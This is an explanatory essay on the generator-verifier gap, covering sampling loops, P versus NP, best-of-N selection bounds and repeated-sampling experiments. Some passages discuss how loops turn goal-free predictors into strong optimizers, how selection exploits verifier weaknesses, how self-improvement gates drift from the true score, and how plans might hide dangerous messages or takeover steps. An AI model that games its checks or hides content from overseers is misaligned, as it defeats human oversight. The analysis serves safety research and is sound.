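# The generator-verifier gap and when loops make a predictor more capable

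## What does it mean for a loop to amplify a predictor?

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all of its probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens. A *predictor* is any model that outputs a probability distribution over what comes next, from which other programs can draw answers.

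Drawing an answer is *sampling*. A program picks one token at random, using the predictor's probabilities as the odds, adds it to the text, asks for a new distribution, and carries on until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a question x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ,

P(answer | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

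Because the draws are random, the same question can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Suppose a predictor writes a working program in two tries out of a hundred. It is nearly useless as a programmer. But if someone could draw a few hundred samples and pick out the ones that work, they would have a fairly good programmer.

A *loop* is an ordinary program that calls the predictor repeatedly and uses earlier outputs to decide what to keep or what to ask next. The *generator* is the part of the loop that proposes candidate solutions, usually the predictor plus the prompt the loop supplies. The *verifier* is whatever accepts, rejects or scores a candidate. It can be a test suite, a person, a second model, the same model with a different prompt, or a real-world trial in which someone builds the thing and sees whether it works.

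Loops of this sort are now everyday tools. Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, defines an AI agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and treats coding agents as brute-force devices for finding solutions. A minimal one looks like this:

```
function solve(task, tests, budget):
    notes = ""
    repeat budget times:
        program = predictor.sample(task + notes)
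        report  = run_tests(program, tests)
        if report.all_passed:
            return program
        notes = program + report.errors
    return "no solution found"
```

`predictor.sample` is the generator and `run_tests` is the verifier. The loop ends when a program passes every test. Otherwise, it adds the failed program and its error messages to the next prompt, so that the next attempt can build on the last one. Without the line that updates `notes`, the attempts would be independent draws. The goal of passing every test is specified in one `if` statement and nowhere in the predictor.

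The same pattern applies beyond debugging. Willison describes an agent that speeds up a slow database query by adding and dropping indexes and timing each version, and another that shrinks a software package while keeping its tests passing. He recommends the method for problems with clear success criteria and a lot of tedious trial and error, and he thinks a good test suite makes an agent much more useful.

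A loop *amplifies* a predictor at a task when the loop's final output succeeds more often than a single sample does. The predictor stays the same. If one sample passes 2% of the time and the loop returns a passing program 60% of the time, the extra 58 percentage points come from checking and repeating. This takes extra samples, so a figure for amplification means little without a budget. In *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, Liu makes the same point about benchmark scores in general, arguing that accuracy should be reported with the money, tokens and number of attempts used to achieve it.

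Developers can also use a verifier earlier, while they are still training the model. They let the model attempt many problems, grade the attempts automatically, and adjust the model so that successful attempts become more likely. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was trained this way and started the trend of "reasoning models". Toner observes in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that automatically graded mathematics and coding problems have been central to these models. Few of the models people use today are therefore strictly bare predictors, because training has already built in some of the gain from checking.

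### Why this matters for AI safety

Much of the worry about advanced AI is about systems that pursue goals. Staying switched on and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system that pursues one may do both, whatever its designers intended. A pure predictor seems to avoid this problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) contrasts training by reward with training to continue human text, which involves no explicit maximization of reward. But it also warns that because people have goals, a model that imitates them can produce text that carries those goals out.

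Loops raise a separate problem, even if the predictor has no goals. If someone asks such a predictor for plans, most samples will be mediocre, some will be good, and a very few will be good in ways that hardly anyone would have thought of. A short program can score each plan by how well it serves some goal, keep the best, ask the predictor to improve it, and repeat until the money runs out. The resulting plan has survived thousands of rounds of selection for that goal, although neither the predictor nor the program has a goal of its own. If the combination reliably reaches outcomes that the predictor alone would reach only very rarely, it is a *strong optimizer*, and an argument that the predictor alone is harmless does not establish that the combination is.

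Researchers who want to build goal-free predictors accept this. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a system with a Predictor, which only estimates how probable statements are, and a Scaffold, the code that calls the Predictor and supplies any agency the system needs. The Predictor also serves as a guardrail: if it estimates that releasing an output would raise the probability of harm above a set threshold, the system withholds the output. Their safety proof covers goals that might arise inside the Predictor. They state that it does not rule out someone using the Predictor as part of an agentic system, and they exclude deliberate misuse from its scope. In *AI Safety* (2026), too, the external scaffold receives the goal, develops the plan and proposes actions, such as deploying a software patch, while the Predictor forecasts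 what would follow.

The risk from a goal-free predictor therefore depends heavily on how much capability a scaffold can add. If loops could add unlimited capability for any goal, a few lines of code would be enough to turn the predictor into a dangerous agent. The common claim about checking and producing suggests that a loop adds optimization only for goals where success is easier to recognize than to achieve. That limit would be reassuring only about the remaining goals.

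### Where the phrase comes from

Most people in the field know the phrase "generator-verifier gap" from Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who had earlier built the first superhuman programs for no-limit poker. In a May lecture, *Parables on the Power of Planning in AI*, Brown (2024) used poker, Go and the negotiation game Diplomacy to show how much search and planning have improved game-playing programs, and pointed to wider uses of the idea in machine learning. Soon after o1 was released, the hosts of the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* asked him what reasoning is.

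Brown answered that reasoning problems are the ones where thinking for longer helps. He offered "generator verifier gap" as a name for what they have in common: it is "really hard to generate a correct solution, but it's much easier to recognize" one. His example was Sudoku, where a person with enough time could run through the possible grids and would recognize the right one on sight. He contrasted this with naming the capital of Bhutan, where two years of thought will not improve the answer, and placed all problems somewhere on the spectrum between the two.

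The following year he gave a similar example in Latent Space's interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. Someone without access to the web either knows a person's date of birth or doesn't, and thinking may at best produce an educated guess. But he also added some qualifications that other people tend to leave out when they repeat the idea. One is that the predictor has to be fairly good to begin with. A pigeon that thinks about chess for a thousand years gets no better at it, and in Brown's view the methods behind reasoning models would have done almost nothing for GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019. Another is that a loop can discard a bad program, but a robot can't undo an action that has broken something, so a loop that acts in the world would need to make its mistakes in a simulation.

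He also rejected the idea that success has to be easy to verify. His evidence was Deep Research, an OpenAI product that writes research reports, a task with no simple test of a good result. But he granted that people can tell a good report from a mediocre one, and that models improve where there is some measure of success. He disputed only the need for an easy, mechanical check, not the need for some way to tell better results from worse.

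In a 2026 interview, The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, the host, Francois Chaubard, treated the gap as Brown's signature idea. He asked whether a model whose training data contained only bubble sort, a slow way of putting a list in order, could discover the much faster merge sort if given enough computation when answering. Brown agreed that it probably would not. But if merge sort has any probability at all, he argued, a million monkeys at typewriters will eventually produce it, and somebody will notice that the list was sorted much faster than before. He thinks much of civilization developed this way. People banged rocks together for a long time, and when a fire started, it was obvious that something important had happened. A better predictor shortens the wait because more of its guesses go in promising directions.

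Brown (2026) points out in the lecture slides *RL for LLMs* that tests for dangerous capabilities typically spend less than $100 on running the model, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million. A test on the smaller budget may miss what the same model can do inside a large loop.

### The claim in three parts

The usual slogan, that loops work where checking is easier than producing, runs together three claims that could be true or false separately.

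1. An easier check is *enough*. Wherever checking a solution is easier than producing one, some loop will do better than the predictor alone.
2. An easier check is *necessary*. Where checking is no easier than producing, no loop will do better than the predictor alone.
3. The *size* of the gap sets the size of the gain. The easier the check is in comparison with producing, the more a loop adds.

Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify, and that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. His law is about training, where the verifier changes the model, so it may not hold for a loop around a fixed predictor, but his examples of how hard tasks are to check apply to both. A Sudoku solution is easy to check, and so is a website on the scale of Instagram, which takes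 a team of engineers years to write and a user very little time to try out. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Checking the facts in an essay can take longer than writing it.

The first claim also has theoretical support. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a learned verifier can turn a weak generator of reasoning steps into one that produces correct chains of reasoning with high probability.

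Taken literally, though, the first claim is too strong. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone else to recover them from the product. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible. Despite this very wide gap, a loop that sampled guesses from a language model would fail, because the chance of drawing the right digits is effectively zero. The claim therefore needs Brown's proviso that the probability be more than zero, and in practice the chance per sample must be high enough to make a correct answer likely within the sampling budget. The third claim needs the same qualification, because the gain depends on the predictor as well as on the gap.

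Only the second claim would reassure anybody, because only it limits what loops can do, but it is also the least secure. According to Brown's slides, Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, went from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of competition problems when researchers took its most common answer to each question. The researchers didn't check the answers, unless agreement among samples counts as a check. The improvement levelled off before 100 samples.

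### Two things that "easier" can mean

In the factoring example, "easier" means that confirming an answer takes far fewer computational steps than finding one. This is a fact about the problem, regardless of who or what is solving it, and the theory of P and NP in computer science is about gaps of this kind. "Easier" can also mean that a given model is right more often when it judges answers than when it produces them, which depends on the model and its training as much as on the problem.

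*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares a chain of reasoning to a path between two points. Producing the chain means finding a path, while checking it only means confirming that each step is valid. The paper concludes that a model that struggles to find a correct answer may still be able to recognize one reliably. The comparison shows that checking is less work, but it doesn't establish that the model will check reliably. For example, a one-word verdict on a long proof takes almost no compute to generate and can easily be wrong.

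Verification can also take longer than generation. A trial that follows patients for decades might be an excellent test of whether a drug extends life, but proposing the drug takes minutes. Brown told Latent Space that this waiting could be a bottleneck in drug discovery.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists three separate requirements for a good verifier. Its acceptances should track the truth, running it should take far fewer resources than producing a candidate, and a generator trained to fool it should not be able to do so systematically. The paper uses "verification gap" for the shortage of such verifiers outside areas like formal proof, program execution and the rules of games. That is nearly the opposite of Brown's usage, in which a large generator-verifier gap helps a loop rather than hindering it.

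Whether there is a gap for the capital of Bhutan depends on which meaning of the gap we use. Brown is right that there is no gap in computation, since there is nothing to work out, but there can be one in accuracy. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that something called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They then asked the models both to supply answers and to judge answers given to them. In every model family, the ability to judge came first. For part of training, models could recognize a fact well above chance while almost never producing it, and the gap usually closed with more exposure. Tests of commercial models on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers showed the same progression. A loop therefore has little to add when a fact appears everywhere, because the model already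 recalls and recognizes it well. If a model has seen a country's capital only a few times, it might name several cities and then pick out the right one, provided the right one was among them.

How well a model judges also depends on which wrong answers it has to reject. Davidson and colleagues give the example of France's capital, where a model can rule out "Banana" far more easily than "London". In a loop, the predictor generates the candidates itself, and a decent predictor will produce plausible errors like "London" far more often than absurd ones like "Banana".

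## Is checking a solution easier than producing one?

Since the early 1970s, computer scientists have worked on a mathematical question, called P versus NP, about whether checking an answer takes fewer computational steps than finding one.

### P, NP and certificates

The standard example is a puzzle called 3-SAT. It has a list of variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₅ is true". Each condition has three parts and is met if at least one of them holds. The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables meets every condition. Checking a proposed setting is easy, because it only requires confirming that each condition has a part that holds. Finding a setting that works seems much harder. A hundred variables have 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need almost 3,000 times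 the age of the universe to try them all.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a *certificate*, a text no longer than a fixed power of n that an algorithm can use to confirm the "yes" in polynomial time. If the answer is "no", the algorithm rejects every text. For 3-SAT, a setting that meets every condition is a certificate.

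Every problem in P is also in NP, because a verifier can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems in NP are not in P, meaning that their answers are quick to check but no algorithm always finds them quickly. The definitions concern yes-or-no questions, but they cover finding solutions too. Someone with a fast yes-or-no algorithm for 3-SAT could find a solution by setting x₁ to true, checking whether the remaining puzzle still has a solution, switching x₁ to false if it doesn't, and repeating this for the other variables.

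In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 lookups, one for each pair. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every set of 300 users, and three billion users form more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ of those sets. The general version of this problem is one of tens of thousands, including 3-SAT, for which a fast algorithm for any one would give fast algorithms for all.

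A proof of P ≠ NP would show that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT puzzle in polynomial time. Most puzzles could still be easy, since an algorithm may be fast on nearly all inputs and slow on a few. SAT solvers, the programs engineers use for such puzzles, often solve very large ones quickly. The proof also wouldn't apply to an ordinary 9×9 Sudoku, because the definitions describe how the work grows as puzzles get bigger, and a 9×9 grid has a fixed size. A single working setting proves that a 3-SAT puzzle has a solution, but nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would always prove that a puzzle has none.

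Loops can help even if P = NP. Solving a system of linear equations is in P, yet a language model that writes out the algebra token by token can make a mistake, and substituting the answer back into the equations exposes it. P = NP would make a difference for harder problems. As Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), it would in theory let people efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long.

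### From a verifier to a solver

The claim that an easier check is *enough* for a loop to work has an exact version. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a method, now called universal search, that turns any fast verifier into a solver. Up to a constant factor, the solver is as fast as the best program for the problem, even if nobody knows what that program is. It works by running every possible program and checking whatever comes out:

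```
function universal_search(puzzle, verify):
    for phase = 1, 2, 3, ...:
        for each program p of at most `phase` bits:
            run p on the puzzle and verify its output,
                for at most 2^(phase - length of p) steps in all
            if the output passes:
                return it
```

Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time. Suppose the best program is ℓ bits long and needs t steps, including the check. It finishes in the first phase where its share reaches t, and the whole search up to that point takes a small multiple of 2^ℓ × t steps. The factor 2^ℓ is a constant because it depends on the program and not on the size of the puzzle. If P = NP, universal search is therefore already a polynomial-time method for finding 3-SAT solutions where they exist.

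Nobody uses it, because the constant is too large. For a program of 125 characters, or 1,000 bits, the constant is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 10³⁰¹. The method would take too long to find even a program that solved the puzzle in a single step.

A good predictor shrinks this constant. Universal search divides its time among programs by length alone, using no information about which ones suit the puzzle. A loop that samples programs from a language model instead tries each program as often as the model writes it. If the model writes the right program with probability q, and each attempt gets t steps, the expected total is about t/q steps. If the 125-character program is 40 tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, then q is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, and the factor 1/q is about 68 instead of 10³⁰¹. With the same verifier but a probability of 10% per token, the factor would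 be 10⁴⁰ and the loop would again be impractical.

### How large is the gap?

If P ≠ NP, solving 3-SAT takes more than polynomial time, but this doesn't establish how much more. For a more specific bound, theorists relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. According to ETH, there is some constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. If c were 0.1, every ten extra variables would double this minimum.

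In October 2026, AI systems at two companies refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal research model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. OpenAI announced its own refutation on October 26. Both companies produced versions of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

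Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out a polynomial factor, it is

2^(C × n × log log n / √log n)

for some constant C. Under ETH the exponent would have to be at least a fixed fraction of n. Here the algorithm divides n by √log n / log log n, a quantity that eventually grows past any limit, so for large enough puzzles the exponent falls below every fixed fraction of n.

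No puzzle that fits in a computer is "large enough" for the algorithm to do anything other than try every possibility. With logarithms to base 2, that quantity is only about 1.03 at a million variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the paper's own parameters to calculate that the algorithm remains a plain exhaustive search until the puzzle has 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (conditions). The observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

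So the refutation narrows the gap that theorists had assumed, but not in any case that a loop could encounter. Its effect on theory is also limited. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed ETH or a stronger version of it. Those proofs have lost their support, but their conclusions may still be true. Fortnow adds on the blog Computational Complexity that the algorithm doesn't help with the traveling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The best algorithms for it still take about 2ⁿ steps for n cities. He also passes on an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux that applies to checking in general. If a standard theoretical computer can check a certificate in T steps, then some algorithm can find the answer in slightly less than exponential time in T. Trying every certificate would take the full exponential time.

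P versus NP remains open. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives informal reasons for expecting P ≠ NP. Many people have looked for a fast 3-SAT algorithm without finding one, and such an algorithm would make every problem in NP easy. Failed attempts had also counted in favor of ETH, which has since been refuted. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Aaronson reports that the refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. He raised it to 96% in November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for calculations built from addition and multiplication. He thinks a proof of P ≠ NP might come the next day or in a year. In December, on Computational Complexity, Fortnow advised readers not to expect one soon.

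Meanwhile, better guessing has achieved more than better worst-case algorithms. Fortnow expects that the new algorithm will never beat the method used in today's practical SAT solvers. On the blog Computational Complexity, he writes that in 2022 he thought AI filling in the details of his proofs was a distant dream, and that models now find the proofs themselves. Apart from breaking codes, he is running out of real-world problems that would still need P = NP. This progress required systems that guess well on the cases people care about, not a fast algorithm for every case.

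### Are easy checks the exception?

P versus NP compares checking with finding only for problems in NP, which by definition have short certificates that are easy to check. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people who draw a general rule from this comparison have selected their examples in advance. The conjecture that P ≠ NP therefore supports a much weaker claim, that checking is easier than producing among problems where checking is easy.

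His counterexample is the halting problem. Some computer programs eventually stop, and others run forever. Writing a program that stops is easy, since one line that prints "hello" will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine whether every given program stops, so checking a proposed example is, in general, impossible.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, replied in the comments that the intuition comes from everyday life rather than complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. He thought the halting example showed only that borderline cases are hard. Someone who has to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall can make one twelve inches tall, and anyone can see that it passes. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches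 would take precise instruments and a definition of "tall", but the person checking can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, someone who receives a program that may or may not halt can say "try again".

This reply fits loops well, because a loop doesn't need a verifier that decides every case correctly. It can discard unclear candidates, provided that enough good ones are clear. This requires extra samples, and a hard task may require many, because all the solutions the predictor can find might be unclear.

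Wentworth answered that the trouble extends beyond borderline cases. Checking gets hard when a property has to hold for all inputs, especially when an adversary is looking for something the checker will miss. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. Writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure. Asking for another attempt doesn't help much if the adversary will design that one to fool the checker too.

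Christiano accepted that verifying arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, but he denied that people need to be able to do so before they can delegate work. A decent chance of catching fraud is often enough to deter it. A hidden flaw may be very hard to find, but it is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out, so people could use AI systems to look for flaws in each other's work. He had looked at entries in a contest for C programs with concealed malicious behavior, and found that lay people could recognize the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation. He asked for examples of flaws that stay hard to recognize even after they are explained.

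Wentworth thought the absence of examples was weak evidence, since people would tend not to notice such flaws. He suggested that unreliable juries might be a case where one lawyer points out a real problem and ordinary people can't verify it. Another commenter objected that juries might go wrong for other reasons, such as unclear instructions. Christiano's better answer was that some fields offer an independent test. If Alice says a program has a security hole and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can demonstrate the hole by breaking into the program.

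One participant raised a problem that the exchange didn't resolve. If people fix each flaw an AI points out until it finds no more, the work may still have flaws that this AI, with this much effort, didn't report. Such a check may be good enough for a web page but far from enough for a system that could do great damage by failing once.

Wentworth's point about adversaries also applies when there is no deliberate deception. In Christiano's sand pile example, the person is simply trying to make a tall pile. Similarly, a loop that draws thousands of samples and keeps whatever passes will favor candidates that exploit the verifier's weaknesses, even if nothing in the predictor is trying to do so.

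### Does the answer come with a proof?

Much of the disagreement in the comments on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* is about what the verifier receives. One commenter proposed a simpler counterexample, the semiprime, which is the product of exactly two primes. Someone can make one by multiplying two large primes, but verifying that a large number is semiprime would seem to require factoring it, the impractical task in Cook's example.

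But if the person who made the number also supplies the two primes, the check takes one multiplication and two quick primality tests. Several commenters made this objection to the halting example. In NP theory, verifying means checking a proof that comes with the answer, which a bare program lacks. A verifier can require both the program and a proof that it stops, and can reject any proof that is too hard to follow. No general method can determine whether a program stops, but checking a written proof that it stops is mechanical.

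Another commenter added that for a fixed yes-or-no problem, checking can never be harder than solving if we can choose what counts as a proof. The verifier can accept an empty proof and run the solver's own method. The same argument shows that every problem in P is also in NP. It doesn't help when the verifier lacks the solver's method, or when the predictor in a loop reaches the right answer but can't justify it.

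The objection is a practical reason for loops to request a certificate along with the solution. Producing both is harder for the generator, but the certificate can make an otherwise infeasible check quick.

### Can a program recognize its own improvements?

A verifier that rejects unclear cases can miss good ones, and this tradeoff becomes sharper when an AI agent proposes changes to itself. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study an automatic *gate*, a verifier that takes the current program p and a proposed replacement q and must decide in finite time whether to accept q. They prove that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

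The proof uses a simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when run on the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. Suppose a perfect gate exists and the current program p scores 0. We can then write a program q that runs the gate on the pair (p, q) and outputs 0 if the gate accepts q, or 1 if the gate rejects it. A theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0, so the gate has accepted a change that is not an improvement. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

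A randomized gate that errs at most a third of the time can't exist either, and neither can a search program that only has to return one real improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their basic theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem of 1953, which rules out any general method for deciding what programs compute. They add an explicit candidate that defeats the gate and an account of when the problem goes away.

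It goes away under limits that practical loops already have. When the number of proposals, the time for generating each one and the time T for testing it are all fixed, a program can run every proposal and return one that beats the current version within T, if one exists. The self-referring trick fails because a candidate that runs the whole search inside itself takes longer than T and scores 0.

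But the guarantee covers only the time-limited score, and Moser and colleagues show how far this can diverge from the true one. For example, an agent might be able to solve all 100 tasks in a test, but each too slowly for the time limit, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one more task but unable to solve one of the remaining slow ones. After 50 updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 50, while the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from 100 to 50. Every update the gate accepted did raise the measured score, and no candidate was designed to deceive it. An occasional test with a longer time limit would have revealed the loss.

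A gate can also require a proof that each change is an improvement. It will then never approve a bad change, but it will reject infinitely many good ones that have no proof. The theorem doesn't cover gates that rely on a person, because a person is not a program guaranteed to reach a decision. The drift example is probably more important for real systems, since it requires only a test with a time limit, while the impossibility result is about a gate that must handle every possible program.

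### Sorting goals by what would confirm success

Some properties have short certificates, such as a satisfying assignment for a 3-SAT puzzle, the factors of a large number, a working attack on a piece of software, or a formal proof of a theorem. For goals like these, a loop can check a solution mechanically with little compute.

Other properties are claims about every possible case. Software is secure if no input breaks it, so a single bad input proves it insecure, but passing tests can't prove it secure while other inputs remain untested. A function that takes a single 64-bit number has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A loop can still search for failures and discard the candidates that fail. Sometimes a proof covers all the cases at once, as the Lean proofs do for the new 3-SAT algorithms, and the property then has a certificate.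 But many plans will never have one. A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gave the example of confirming that a plan contains no hidden dangerous message, which reading the plan doesn't establish even when the plan is innocent. The commenter thought it might be even harder to tell whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy for taking over the world, since that depends on what could follow.

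Nobody can specify exactly what makes a good education or a fair peace settlement. The true score in the self-improvement theorem at least has an exact definition, although no program can compute it. People can often tell better from worse without a definition, as Brown argued about research reports, so a loop can work from their ratings. But the loop then searches for high ratings, and where those differ from what people wanted, a longer search will find more results that are rated highly but aren't what they wanted.

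## How much does selection add when the check is perfect?

A perfect verifier accepts every correct candidate and rejects every wrong one. A proof checker comes close, but many other verifiers accept some wrong candidates. With a perfect verifier, the gain from selection depends only on the probability p that a single sample is correct and the number of samples k.

One sample fails with probability 1 − p. If the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one is correct is the *coverage*, which papers also write as pass@k:

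coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Let E be the expected number of tries until one succeeds. The loop always makes one try. With probability 1 − p that try fails, and the loop is back where it started, with E more tries expected. So E = 1 + (1 − p) × E, which gives E = 1/p.

If p is 0.01, a loop needs 100 tries on average to succeed. But 100 samples include a success only 63% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. A 99% chance of success takes 459 samples, or about 4.6 million if p is one in a million. While k is far below 1/p, coverage is close to k × p, so doubling the samples nearly doubles the chance of success. Well beyond 1/p, extra samples add little, because the loop has probably succeeded already.

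### Selection measured in bits

Many goals, such as making a program fast, can be met to different degrees. For these a loop can use *best-of-N*, which means drawing N samples and keeping the one the verifier scores highest. The loop can only return an output it drew, and any given output is at most N times as likely to appear among N samples as in one. So best-of-N can't make any output more than N times as likely as the predictor makes it.

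Each doubling of probability counts as one bit, so selecting among N samples adds at most log₂ N bits. That is about 10 bits for a thousand samples and 20 for a million, and each further bit requires twice as many samples. This limit applies to choosing among finished, independent samples. Checking work before it is finished can add more.

Noam Brown compares a $100 safety test with a $10 million effort by a state. The state spends 100,000 times as much, so selection adds at most 16.6 bits. That is still enough to make a rare outcome likely to appear. An outcome that occurs in one out of 50,000 of the $100 tests has about an 86% chance of occurring at least once in the $10 million run.

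The figure log₂ N is the most that any one output can gain. The average gain, taken over the outputs the loop returns, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the loop's distribution and the predictor's. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses it to measure how much optimization has taken place. For a loop that keeps the first sample that passes, the divergence is −log p, or 6.6 bits when p is 0.01. For best-of-N there is a standard formula, in natural units (one unit is 1.44 bits):

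divergence = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The derivation of the formula starts by ranking all outputs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single sample is equally likely to have any rank u, while the best of N has rank u with density N × u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected outputs gives the formula. With 100 samples, the result is 3.6 nats, or 5.2 bits.

This formula is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though researchers had often quoted it as exact. It is exact only in the idealized case where the same output never comes up twice, and nearly exact when N² × δ is far below 1, where δ is the probability of the predictor's most likely output. Their counterexample is a coin flip in which heads is the better result. Best-of-N returns tails only if every flip is tails, so the divergence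 never exceeds one bit, while the formula grows without limit. Similarly, in any pass-or-fail task, once a loop nearly always finds a correct answer, more samples change nothing and the divergence stops at −log p.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to a family of measures that give increasing weight to the outputs whose probability rose most. At the extreme end, the bound becomes log N, the same limit the simple counting argument gives.

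The best score rises even more slowly than bits as the number of samples grows. If the predictor's scores follow a bell curve, the best of N samples is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. This limit is 3.0 for a hundred samples, 4.3 for ten thousand and 5.3 for a million.

### Selection amplifies what is already plausible

Selection multiplies the predictor's own probability of success, so it can make an unlikely success reliable but can do very little for one the predictor almost never produces. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *The Coverage Principle*. They compare the predictor with a source of good answers and ask how often the source gives an answer that the predictor is at least N times less likely to give. N samples will probably miss those answers, and best-of-N succeeds if and only if they are rare.

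The usual measure of a predictor's quality averages over all the text it predicts, so it can hide poor coverage. In an experiment with a graph reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that the average kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. They also think a predictor is unlikely to cover a task well unless its training data does.

Training a model to reason can have a similar drawback. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes a pattern in which training raises success on the first attempt but lowers coverage over many attempts. A model that is better in ordinary use may therefore be a worse generator for a loop that makes a very large number of attempts.

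### When is sampling cheaper than a better predictor?

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of one attempt by its probability of success to get the expected cost of a correct answer. A loop also has to pay for its checks. If generating a candidate costs g and checking it costs c, the expected cost of a correct answer is (g + c)/p. Suppose a better predictor costs G per sample and succeeds with probability q. Looping over the weaker one is cheaper when

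(g + c) / p < (G + c) / q

If checks are almost free, the weaker predictor costs less per correct answer whenever the price ratio G/g is larger than the success ratio q/p. As checks get more expensive, the price of generating matters less, and the stronger predictor costs less per correct answer because it needs fewer checks.

For example, suppose the weak predictor costs one cent per sample and succeeds 1% of the time, while the strong one costs $10 per sample and succeeds half the time. With a test suite that costs a tenth of a cent to run, a correct answer costs $1.10 on average from the weak predictor and $20 from the strong one. If an expert charges $50 to check each candidate instead, the averages are $5,001 and $120.

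Better predictors also keep getting cheaper. Erol and colleagues found that the lowest cost of correctly answering a complex quantitative problem roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025, mostly because of new models. A loop that is the cheapest option today may therefore soon cost more than using a better predictor.

### Ten thousand tries per problem

Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on repeated sampling, in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew 10,000 samples per problem from two Llama 3 models on grade-school word problems, harder mathematics problems, formal proofs in Lean and competitive programming. They also ran an agent built on DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 times per issue on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects on GitHub. No attempt used information from earlier ones. Lean checked the proofs,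 and software tests checked the two programming tasks. For the grade-school and harder mathematics problems, the researchers used the answer key, so coverage there is what a loop would achieve with a perfect verifier.

On SWE-bench Lite, the agent solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. About 11% of the issues had tests that gave inconsistent results, but leaving out those issues made little difference.

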